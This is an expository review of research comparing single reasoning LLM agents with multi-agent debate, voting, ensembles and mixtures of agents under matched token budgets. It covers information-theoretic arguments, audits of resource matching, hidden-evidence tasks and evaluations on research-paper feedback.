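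- Parallel roles: workers with different roles each analyse the whole question, and an aggregator combines their work.
- Debate: agents answer, critics look for flaws in an opponent's answer and offer a better one, and a judge picks one of two final answers.
- Ensemble: several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

The agents in this debate shared less than those in Du's, who read one another's full solutions. The debaters and critics here passed on only their answers, so one agent's argument could not persuade another. The ensemble also differs from self-consistency, because a model chose the winning answer instead of a program counting votes.

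### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela also gave a theoretical reason to favour one agent. Let $C$ be everything the task gives the model, $Y$ the right answer, and $M$ a message that an agent writes after reading $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent derives $M$ from $C$, perhaps with some randomness that has nothing to do with $Y$.
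2. A theorem called the data processing inequality therefore guarantees that $I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$.
3. So an ideal reader of $C$ answers at least as accurately as an ideal reader of $M$.

Suppose a passage states that a bridge opened in 1932 and that its engineer was born in 1880, and the question is what age the engineer reached that year. The answer, 52, follows from the passage. If an agent reports the opening date only as "in the early 1930s", and any year from 1930 to 1933 is equally likely, the next agent has a one in four chance of answering correctly. A better message would include both exact years, but no message could make the answer more certain than the passage does.

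Tran and Kiela conclude from this that a single agent uses a fixed token budget more efficiently if it uses its context perfectly. They predict that teams will catch up when a single agent uses its context badly or when teams use more compute.

### Real models are not ideal readers

The inequality compares someone who reads only the message with someone who reads the whole context. But agents in a debate can usually read the question as well as the messages. An ideal reader of both has exactly as much information as an ideal reader of the context alone, so the inequality gives neither an advantage.

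A bigger problem is that the same theorem applies to a reasoning trace, which is also derived from the context. An ideal reader would therefore gain nothing from thinking before answering. Yet in Tran and Kiela's results, the single agent's average accuracy rose from 29.0% with 100 thinking tokens to 42.6% with 10,000. The extra tokens gave the model no new information about the question, but they helped it use the information it already had.

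Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They limit the reader to a set of prediction methods $\mathcal{V}$ and define the usable information in $X$ about $Y$ as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where the two terms are the lowest average prediction loss that those methods can reach without $X$ and with it. An encrypted message and its decrypted text contain the same information in the classical sense. For a reader who can't break the code, however, the encrypted version has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar point about mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information.

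Language models can also fail to use information they have. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave a Qwen model a complete coded table of 1,024 entries and asked for one of them. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens and all 25 with up to 32,768. With the 4,096-token limit, it also got all 25 right when another agent held the table and sent only the requested entry, which was far less information but easier to use.

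Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts the theorem for ideal readers but points out that it doesn't rank debate against self-consistency when both use the same number of tokens, since communication is one way for a limited model to use computation. Nor does it rank debate against a single trace. The theorem is even less decisive for questions that models answer from memory. An agent that recalls the right company founder adds no information to the context in the classical sense, but it spares the next agent from having to recall the name. Only an experiment can show whether this is worth the tokens.

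### The results

The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the eight model-benchmark pairs. "Longer prompt" means the single agent was told to consider several interpretations of the question.

| Budget | One agent | Longer prompt | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
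| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent trailed debate by 8 points at 100 tokens, led by 3.0 at 1,000, and led by only 0.6 at 10,000. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 0.2 points ahead on average across all six budgets, but that average depends heavily on the smallest budget, 100 tokens. Across the other five, debate trails by an average of 1.4 points.

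The averages also combine two quite different patterns. Here are the scores for one agent and for debate, with the open models (Qwen and DeepSeek's Llama) separated from the Gemini models:

| Budget | Open, one agent | Open, debate | Gemini, one agent | Gemini, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 45.6 |
| 500 | 32.5 | 28.7 | 45.5 | 47.4 |
| 1,000 | 34.2 | 29.1 | 49.4 | 48.4 |
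| 2,000 | 34.8 | 31.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| 5,000 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| 10,000 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 50.1 | 51.8 |

At budgets of 500 or more thinking tokens, one agent beat debate in all 20 comparisons with the open models. With Gemini, debate won 12 of the 20, tied one and lost seven. The near-tie at 10,000 tokens is an average of debate's 3-point loss with the open models and its gain of almost 2 points with Gemini.

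The open models' scores also look as if thinking and multi-agent structure substitute for each other. Debate helped by about 2 points at 100 thinking tokens, a rough stand-in for thinking off, and hurt by 3 with plenty of thinking, an interaction of about −5 points. But a 100-token limit cuts a trace off almost as soon as it starts, and agents may do some reasoning in their messages, which the thinking budget apparently doesn't count. The parallel-roles workers, for example, had instructions to write out their analysis. With DeepSeek's model on FRAMES, that design scored 42.7% at 100 tokens, against 36.5% for one agent.

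Dividing a budget could also explain why debate trailed most at 1,000 tokens, with no loss of information between agents. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, describe the share of its best accuracy that an agent reaches with $g$ thinking tokens by the curve

$$\phi(g) = \frac{g^{\kappa}}{g^{\kappa} + g_0^{\kappa}},$$

where $g_0$ is the length at which it reaches half and $\kappa$ sets the steepness. Take $g_0 = 300$ and $\kappa = 2$ as an invented case. One agent with 1,000 tokens reaches 92% of its best accuracy, while each of five agents with 200 tokens reaches only 31%. With 10,000 tokens to share, each of the five reaches 98% and the split hardly matters.

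Tran and Kiela's budget excludes the tokens agents read, but Nguyen and colleagues count them too. In their experiments, reading and thinking share one token window, and self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. The gap between the two methods nearly disappeared when the window was large.

### A limit on thinking, not an amount

The budgets were caps, and the single agent used far fewer tokens than the higher caps allowed. These are the MuSiQue results with a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens, with the average number used in brackets. Google's interface reported the Gemini counts.

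| Model | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.1% (1,462) | 24.4% (4,465) |
| DeepSeek's Llama, 70B | 41.7% (724) | 36.0% (2,506) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% (1,687) | 35.4% (4,390) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% (1,522) | 45.8% (6,615) |

This strengthens the case for one agent with the open models, since the single agent scored higher with about a third of the thinking tokens. It weakens the case for debate with Gemini, since debate used about three or four times as many tokens to get its lead. A single agent could have used the same number of tokens for several samples and a majority vote, but Tran and Kiela didn't test that. Their closest design, the ensemble, scored 44.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 5,764 tokens.

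We also can't tell from these runs how the single agent would have done if it had kept thinking. Its accuracy hardly rose when the cap went from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the number of tokens it used also rose much less than the cap.

### Counting tokens that nobody can see

Tran and Kiela ran the open models themselves, so they could stop a trace at an exact length. For Gemini, they had to rely on a token budget set through Google's interface. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, the model may use more or fewer tokens than this budget, and the lowest budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 128 tokens.

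That minimum probably accounts for debate's large lead at the smallest budget. If every call can use at least 128 tokens, several calls can't be held to 100 in total. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the single agent used 84 thinking tokens and scored 36.8%, while debate used 317 and scored 64.9%. At a nominal budget of 500, debate still used only 315 tokens while the single agent used 494, and debate's lead fell from 28 points to 6. The 100-token comparison for this model is therefore unmatched and shouldn't count in debate's favour.

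Tran and Kiela also found that, with Gemini 2.5 Flash capped at 10,000 thinking tokens, the interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens on MuSiQue but returned only 251 words of thoughts, or about 359 tokens. They called the reported count highly inflated and suggested that it might include reasoning that never appears as text.

Google's guide offers a simpler explanation. The interface returns a summary of the thoughts, while the budget and the bill apply to the full version, so the visible text can stay at 350 tokens however long the full version becomes. A team of several calls produces several summaries, so its visible text will look longer even if it thinks less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a budget of 1,000, the sequential team returned more visible text than the single agent (about 693 tokens against 390) but had a lower reported count (644 against 816). The reported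 count seems the better measure of how much each one thought.

But nobody outside Google can check that count. *Token Inflation* (2026) argues that more openness still wouldn't guarantee accurate audits while the provider controls the evidence. Nothing suggests that Google's counts are wrong, but any attempt to match token budgets on a commercial model relies on the provider's own figures.

Repeating the experiment on newer models would be even harder. For Gemini 3 and later, Google recommends setting a thinking level such as "low" or "high" instead of a token budget, and warns that a budget may cause unexpected performance with Gemini 3 Pro.

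### Where debate kept its lead

Debate beat the single agent at every budget with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. Differences in token use can't explain all of this lead, because debate scored higher with fewer reported tokens at budgets of 500 and 1,000. At 1,000, debate scored 44.4% with 661 tokens, and the single agent scored 41.3% with 816. At 500, debate scored 43.5% and the single agent scored 39.1%.

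The published confidence intervals don't help much in judging these gaps. The interval for debate's score of 45.8% at the highest budget runs from 46.1% to 47.7%, which doesn't contain the score. Tran and Kiela's question-by-question comparison of one agent with the sequential team offers a rough alternative. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, exactly one of the two was right on 196 of 1,175 questions. If debate and the single agent disagree about as often, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and chance could easily produce gaps of up to 2.3 points. Debate's lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger than that, at least 3 points at every budget, but its leads with Gemini 2.5 Flash are at most 1.6 points at budgets of 500 and above and could be due to chance.

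Debate's advantage may come partly from the ordinary single-agent prompt, which tells Gemini to think step by step but also to be "as succinct as possible". The longer prompt asks for something like internal deliberation: Gemini has to identify ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations and choose between them. On MuSiQue, the longer prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at every budget, and the model then scored above debate every time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 2,000 thinking tokens, it brought the single agent level with debate, at 44.9% against 44.8%. At 1,000 tokens it made no real difference, and debate stayed 3 points ahead.

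But the prompt lowered both Gemini models' scores by about 7 points on FRAMES with a budget of 1,000 tokens, and it didn't help the open models consistently. It also lengthened Gemini's thinking. On MuSiQue at the highest cap, Gemini 2.5 Flash reportedly used 3,000 tokens with the prompt and 1,687 without it. The gain could therefore come from the extra length as much as from weighing interpretations.

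In a separate test without a cap, Tran and Kiela compared one agent with the sequential team on five Gemini versions, from 2.0 Flash-Lite to 3 Pro. The single agent clearly led only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't write a long trace, by 34.7% to 30.8%. The other four gaps were 0.3 points or less. So the single agent's advantage over this team didn't grow as models improved or began to deliberate. Small differences may not be reliable, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 29.6% alone in this test and 33.8% at a cap of 10,000 in the main experiment, although the two conditions should be almost the same.

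### How each side goes wrong

Tran and Kiela sorted the MuSiQue questions by which system answered correctly at a budget of 1,000:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 265 | 209 |
| Only the single agent right | 124 | 96 |
| Only the sequential team right | 72 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 714 | 810 |

In the cases that only the team got right, the single agent tended to explore too little. With Gemini, its thoughts mentioned an average of 4.8 people, places or other entities, compared with 9.5 for the team. The right answer appeared in the team's thoughts in 41.7% of these 72 cases. It appeared in the single agent's thoughts in nine (12.5%), but the agent then gave a different answer.

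The team typically failed by drifting away from the question. It covered many entities but lost track of the conditions the answer had to meet, while the single agent's reasoning stayed much closer to the question's wording. In 23 of the cases that only the single agent got right, Gemini's team had found the correct answer but dropped it at the end. Its aggregator had instructions not to solve the question itself, which may have made such mistakes harder to catch.

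These descriptions fit the examples but do less to explain them. A system that gets a question wrong will naturally mention the right answer less often, so that part of the evidence is nearly circular. The team of Gemini agents also named about twice as many entities as the single agent in all four groups, including the one where the team lost, while the Qwen team named only slightly more than the single agent. For Gemini, Tran and Kiela were presumably reading summaries, which may omit entities that the model considered.

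The single agent's lead over the sequential team is about three standard errors for Qwen and almost four for Gemini, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the team got some questions right that the single agent missed. With Gemini, the single agent answered 33.1% of the questions correctly, and always choosing the right system for each question would have raised that to 39.2%. Gao and colleagues had found a similar overlap between single agents and teams.

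Tran and Kiela also rephrased the questions to see whether the result depended on familiar wording. The single agent stayed 2.5 to 6 points ahead of the sequential team on every version. A thorough rewrite by Gemini raised most scores, which they took as a sign that models had partly memorised the original questions. Clearer wording seems at least as likely an explanation, since a memorised question should get harder when its words change.

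### Damaging the trace

Tran and Kiela's theory predicts that teams of agents become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of its context. They tested this by damaging text available to Qwen3 on MuSiQue, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. The main text describes damaging the context before the model runs, but according to the appendix, a program let the model write its reasoning trace, damaged the trace but not the question, and then had the model answer.

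The program deleted words, replaced them with a mask symbol, replaced tokens with random ones, or inserted sentences on a similar topic that had nothing to do with the answer. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Damage | One agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% masked | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| 50% masked | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 30% replaced | 24.3 | 21.7 |
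| 50% replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 distractor sentences | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team overtook the single agent when the program masked or replaced 70% of the trace. By the same rough calculation as before, its 1.1-point lead after masking could be due to chance, but its 2.5-point lead after replacement probably isn't.

The team overtook the single agent because the single agent's accuracy fell while the team's hardly changed. One possible reason is that each step of the team writes its result outside the trace, where the damage apparently didn't reach, so the next step reads it intact. A single agent that kept notes outside its trace might have stayed just as accurate, in which case the benefit would come from the notes and wouldn't require separate agents.

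This is still the closest the study comes to the direct test of substitution, in which an experimenter spoils the deliberation in a trace but keeps its length. With an intact trace, the team scored 3.1 points lower than the single agent, and with 70% of the trace replaced, it scored 2.5 points higher. A usable trace and a chain of separate calls therefore seem to substitute for each other to some extent. But random replacement destroys facts and calculations along with any questioning or correction, so the result can't show that losing the deliberation made the difference. With 70% replaced, the single agent scored 20.0%, the same as with a budget of only 100 tokens.

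Distractor sentences are closer to ordinary use than scrambled words are, because long traces fill up with irrelevant material. Even 30 distractors lowered the single agent's score by only 0.4 points, leaving it 2.3 points ahead of the team. This is a mild test, though, because a trace of at most 1,000 tokens is far shorter than those in tasks that outgrow one context.

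## Autumn 2026: audits of how much communication itself adds

Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens, while other studies matched the number of agents, turns or samples, and the studies reached different conclusions about multi-agent systems. In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used the PACE method to re-examine nine such studies and check what resources each side of every comparison had used.

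### Samples, thinking and agents

PACE classifies methods by which model calls read which text. A thread is a series of calls that read only the task and the series' own earlier output. "More samples" means several one-call threads whose answers are combined by a fixed rule, usually a majority vote. "More thinking" means one long thread. "More agents" means that at least one call reads another thread's output. Under this definition, a model that reads ten answers and picks one counts as communication, but a program that counts votes does not.

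For each system, PACE records six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens read and written, money, delay, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Two different designs will almost never match on all six, so an auditor has to decide which resources matter before looking at the scores.

The debate and the baseline don't have to use exactly the same number of tokens, because showing that debate helped takes a different baseline from showing that it didn't. Suppose a debate scores 72% with 10,000 tokens. If a vote also scores 72% with 8,000 tokens, the debate has gained nothing over what was possible without communication within 10,000 tokens. If the vote scores 70% with 8,000 tokens, we can't tell, since it might have reached 73% with the other 2,000. To credit the debate with a gain, we need a vote that used at least 10,000 tokens and still scored lower.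 Even then, the gain is only over that vote, and some other method without communication might do better.

Choi and colleagues' vote on the debaters' opening answers fits this rule well. The vote necessarily used less compute than the debate that followed, so wherever it scored as high, the debate produced no gain.

For total tokens, the formula given earlier converts a debate into a number of independent answers. Take three agents, two rounds, and answers four times as long as the prompt, so that $r = 0.8$:

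$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r = 3\times 2 + 1\times 3\times 2\times 0.8 = 6 + 4.8 = 10.8.$$

Three agents exchanging messages over two rounds make six calls. In the second round, each agent also reads two messages, each 0.8 times as long as one call's prompt and answer together, which adds the equivalent of 4.8 calls. The total is 10.8, so a fair vote would have 11 samples.

Token use rises quickly from there. Five agents over three rounds use as many tokens as 47 samples, or 75 if every agent rereads the messages from all earlier rounds.

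### Nine studies, counted again

The audit covers 516 multi-agent configurations, including those of Smit, Zhang, Choi, Tran and Kiela, and Yubin Kim. Five of the studies compared the same systems with both a single greedy answer (the model takes the most probable token at every step) and a set of samples, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it only matched or lost to the sampled baseline.

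The other 70 systems stayed ahead, though some also used more tokens than the samples did. Only 15 of the 53 lost leads had been clearly larger than chance would produce, so most were doubtful even before the baseline changed.

These are the average differences, with a minus sign where the multi-agent system did worse:

| Baseline | Average difference |
|---|---|
| One greedy answer | −0.032 |
| Several samples | −0.051 |
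| A matched or capped resource | −0.012 |
| The last two together | −0.042 |

Multi-agent systems therefore scored 4.2 percentage points lower, on average, than baselines given multiple samples or a matched budget. The first row is more surprising because they scored lower than even a single greedy answer. Zhang and colleagues' 180 configurations account for nearly all of that gap. Without them, I estimate from the published study averages that it would be about half a point.

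Under the rule about baselines, 356 of the 516 configurations failed to beat a baseline that used no more resources than they did. Another 51 beat a baseline that used at least as many, and 109 remain undetermined. Of the 51 wins, 32 come from Tran and Kiela's study. Its multi-agent systems gained 7.7 points on average at the 100-token budget, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's debates exceeded that budget, so some of the 32 wins probably shouldn't count.

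All eight studies with sampled or matched baselines have negative averages, but only if Tran and Kiela's sequential team is included. That team's calls form a single chain, which counts as more thinking under PACE's own definitions. Without it, their study's average rises from −0.7 points to +0.2.

The selection of studies matters more, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi didn't draw them at random and six of the nine were designed to test multi-agent claims sceptically. A statistical model of the results also predicts a wide range for the next study. If the single agent scores 70%, the multi-agent average could plausibly fall between 58% and 73%.

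The average shortfall was 2.8 points for reasoning models and 5.3 for ordinary ones. If other agents were redundant because of deliberation in the trace, one might expect reasoning models to show the larger shortfall. But all of Tran and Kiela's models write long traces, and their single agent did not use voting, so the smaller shortfall may reflect a weaker baseline.

### A debate with the wrong messages

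Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions. The model answered each question 16 times independently, which gave a curve of voting accuracy against tokens. Five copies then debated for three rounds. Debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, and voting scored 58.1% with 13,982. The difference before rounding, debate minus vote, was −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5. There was no measured gain from debate, but a small one remains possible.

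In a placebo version of the debate, each agent read messages about a different question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones. This version scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than when the five agents read one another's actual arguments.

The real messages did make the agents agree. All five ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled much more often after a debate.

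A mixture of agents, in which several copies propose answers and another call reads them all and writes a new one, did even worse. It scored 7.2 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

The planned comparison between debate and longer thinking showed little, because this model has no thinking mode. When prompted to think more, it used slightly fewer tokens.

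### Evidence that only one agent has

In all these tests, every agent had the same question and the same material, so for an ideal reader the messages could add no information, as Tran and Kiela's argument implies. That changes if the agents hold different evidence. Let $X_{\text{shared}}$ be what everyone has, $X_1,\dots,X_K$ the private evidence of each agent, and $Y$ the right answer. Communication can add information only if

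$$I(Y;\, X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) > 0,$$

meaning that the private pieces, taken together, reduce the uncertainty that remains after reading the shared material.

The phrase "taken together" is essential because one message can be useless without the other. Suppose three agents each have one random bit, 0 or 1, and must say whether the number of ones is odd or even. An agent that knows only its own bit has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Learning a second bit leaves the chance at 50%, because the third could still make the total odd or even. Once the agent learns the third bit, it knows the answer. Voting and longer thinking don't help agents who each know only one bit, but two short messages solve the problem.

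The condition makes a gain possible without guaranteeing one. Agents also have to mention what they know, and the others have to use it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Hidden Profile, a type of task that psychologists devised to study how groups share information. Five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour a decoy. Six more criteria favour the right candidate, and each agent sees only two of those. These are the results over 200 items:

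| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | – |
| Placebo debate, split evidence | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate, split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote of five, split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30, split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate beat voting here by 7.3 points in the main analysis, which uses a smoothed estimate of 10.9% for the vote. A stricter estimate cuts the lead to 3.5 points, which could be chance. Debate beat the vote of 30, which used nearly as many tokens, by 17.2 points.

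Yet debate did worse than irrelevant messages and worse than picking at random. In logs from this task, 79% of the opening answers named the decoy. More votes make that majority more certain to win, so the vote of 30 was almost always wrong. Discussion had a similar effect. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, the agent abandoned it only 4% of the time in a real debate, against 63% when the messages were irrelevant. The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by breaking up a false consensus, and the agents then did about as well as guessing.

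Disclosure was the missing step, since the agents all mentioned every one of their private criteria in only 6% of the items. A small follow-up with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek suggests that long reasoning traces can make this worse. Private thinking that the other agents couldn't read made up 94% of the model's text. The model solved all 50 items when it had the full evidence and none when the evidence was split among agents.

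### A deficit that came from the context window

Long traces can also worsen a debate's results for a purely technical reason. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three-round debates among three agents with a vote among nine samples, using 23 open models, most of them small and several of them reasoning models. In the initial results, debate scored 1.84 points lower than the vote.

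A debate's transcript grows with every round, and some of these models wrote tens of thousands of thinking tokens per turn. Five of them ran with context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Once the transcript filled the window, an agent had no room to write and returned an empty answer, which the scoring program marked wrong. With seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of final answers on some tasks were empty.

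Excluding the affected runs reduced the deficit to 0.30 points. Repeating them with a window of 131,000 tokens reduced it to 0.06.

A developer can avoid the problem by making the window at least as large as the number of agents times rounds times tokens per turn. Three agents that each write 10,000 tokens per round for three rounds need a window of about 90,000 tokens. The error is easy to mistake for evidence that debate hurts reasoning models, and any earlier comparison that ran such models in a small window could contain it.

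The corrected accuracies are averages over all 23 models, in per cent:

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Only the common-sense difference between debate and voting is larger than chance would easily produce. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but the debaters also read one another's work, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Voting is therefore preferable where the two methods perform equally well.

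The arguments did help, however. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%, a net shift toward correct answers that Choi and colleagues had looked for and hardly found. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat through the fifth round. But nine independent samples were at least as accurate with the same amount of text.

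In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that debates improved if the agents were different models. Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether this benefit depended on discussion, comparing each of 80 teams of three different models with a vote among samples from the same three. Voting scored one point higher on average, so the benefit of mixing models came from pooling their answers and didn't require discussion. Long reasoning within each model, followed by a vote, worked best in their experiments.

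### Arguing without changing one's answer

A vote after a debate will look much like a vote before it if agents rarely change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured how often they do, using recent models including three versions of GPT-5.6. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys. At each turn, the model was instructed to be friendly, neutral or hostile, and it reported how far it agreed with the previous speaker and which survey option it now chose.

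Tone had a large effect on what the models wrote. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. An outside model that read only the text mostly gave the same ratings, so the text itself did express disagreement.

Answers rarely changed during discussion. In the two-member groups, models switched options after only 4% to 5% of turns. Members chose the same option in their last turn as in their opening opinion in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Switches were concentrated in the few cases where a model reported strong agreement with someone who had just pushed back against it. After pushback, Qwen3.8-27B usually lowered its rating of its own earlier statement from complete agreement to mostly agreeing, but kept the same option.

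Opinion questions may exaggerate this stability, because no fact or calculation can settle them and members who started with the same option had little reason to change it. Qian didn't test whether debate improved the answers. But reasoning models also rarely changed their answers in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, where the questions had right answers. Counting disagreements in the text overstates how much models reconsider, both in debates and in single traces.

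### A study in which communication won

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion from most of the audited studies. They ran Llama 3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with many settings for each method and up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer. These were the best results:

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
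|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | – | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

In the mixture, each layer of proposers reads and rewrites the previous layer's answers, and a final model call combines them. The mixture also did better in selected checks on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. A single model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer did worse than one that answered once, as had sometimes happened with self-criticism in 2023.

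Part of the disagreement with PACE comes from how compute is measured. Wunderlich and colleagues used estimated running time. A model can read a long message in parallel but has to write its answer token by token, so reading takes much less time than writing. The token formula with $r = 0.8$ counts four agents over two rounds as 17.6 samples, 9.6 of which are for reading one another's messages. If reading were not counted, the total would be 8. The same debate can therefore use many tokens but take little time, and both measurements can be right.

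That can't be the whole explanation. The vote already performed best with 10 samples, so adding more to match the debate's token count wouldn't have helped.

Chance may account for much of the rest. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. Debate's lead of 1.3 points is smaller than that, and the mixture's lead of 2.7 is borderline. The table shows each method's best setting, chosen after the results were in, and debate and the mixture each had two settings to vary, while the vote had one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts both results as undetermined because they come from a published chart and are not matched question by question.

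Model size could matter too. On the same benchmark, a mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2.7 points above it with the 70-billion-parameter one. Perhaps the smaller model is too weak to combine other answers well. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced only the last call in their large mixture with the small model, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points. This is only a partial check, because the large model still combined the answers in the earlier layers.

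The experiments didn't include any reasoning models, which the paper lists as a limitation. The result is a good reason to doubt that voting always beats communication, but it can't show whether communication still helps once a model writes a long reasoning trace.

### Feedback on research papers

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. A program can't count two pieces of advice on a research paper as the same vote, so debate might be more useful for that kind of task.

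Havranek and Irsova (2026) tested this in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* For each of 44 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, they asked the economists who wrote it to rank three AI reports on the paper by how useful each was for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model, and the other two came from debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. All three reports had the same length and layout, and the economists didn't know which was which.

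The authors preferred the single pass. On a scale from first to third, they ranked it an average of 0.66 places ahead of one tool and 0.57 ahead of the other, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The second tool used about 30 times as many tokens.

Limiting all reports to the same length may have put the debate tools at a disadvantage if their discussions found more problems than a report could hold. The papers were also finished, so the authors judged how useful the advice seemed without having to act on it. Still, the experiment was preregistered, its designers had hoped for the opposite result, and the judges knew the papers better than anyone.

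Agents can also use discussion to discard weak comments. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), agents with different roles each write at most three comments on a paper, then judge one another's comments. The system drops any comment that at least three of the five other agents oppose, and the writers can revise or withdraw the rest. This is a narrower use of discussion than writing the whole report.

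Scoring is a simpler task with no single right answer, and the models' scores can be averaged. In *CLIN* (2026), a framework for rating the creativity of short Persian literary texts, Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude scored each text separately and then debated their scores. The debate did not clearly bring the scores closer to human ratings, and it performed about as well as a majority vote.

Much of the research on open-ended tasks uses a model as the judge, which may favour debate. When Havranek and Irsova had Gemini rank the three reports in place of the authors, it ranked the debate tool first, which cost 30 times as much. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first.

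## What separate agents can supply that one reasoning trace cannot

In most of the debates described so far, every agent had the same question and material. The large agent systems that companies have built since 2025 usually split the work. Each agent reads documents or tries ideas that the others haven't seen, so its messages can give them new evidence. A model can't obtain that evidence by arguing with itself in one trace. It could read all the documents itself, one after another, but only with a large enough context window and enough time.

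### Room beyond one context window

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the work, and sub-agents with their own context windows search in parallel. The lead saves its plan to an external memory because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens in its context window. The sub-agents think between searches and return only their findings. The lead then decides whether to start more sub-agents, and a final agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

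This design lets a team read far more than fits in one agent's context window. Suppose ten sub-agents each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and send the lead agent a 2,000-token report. Together they read 1.5 million tokens, more than seven times what fits in the lead's window, but their reports take up only 20,000.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search among sub-agents, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, so the improvement could be from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%.

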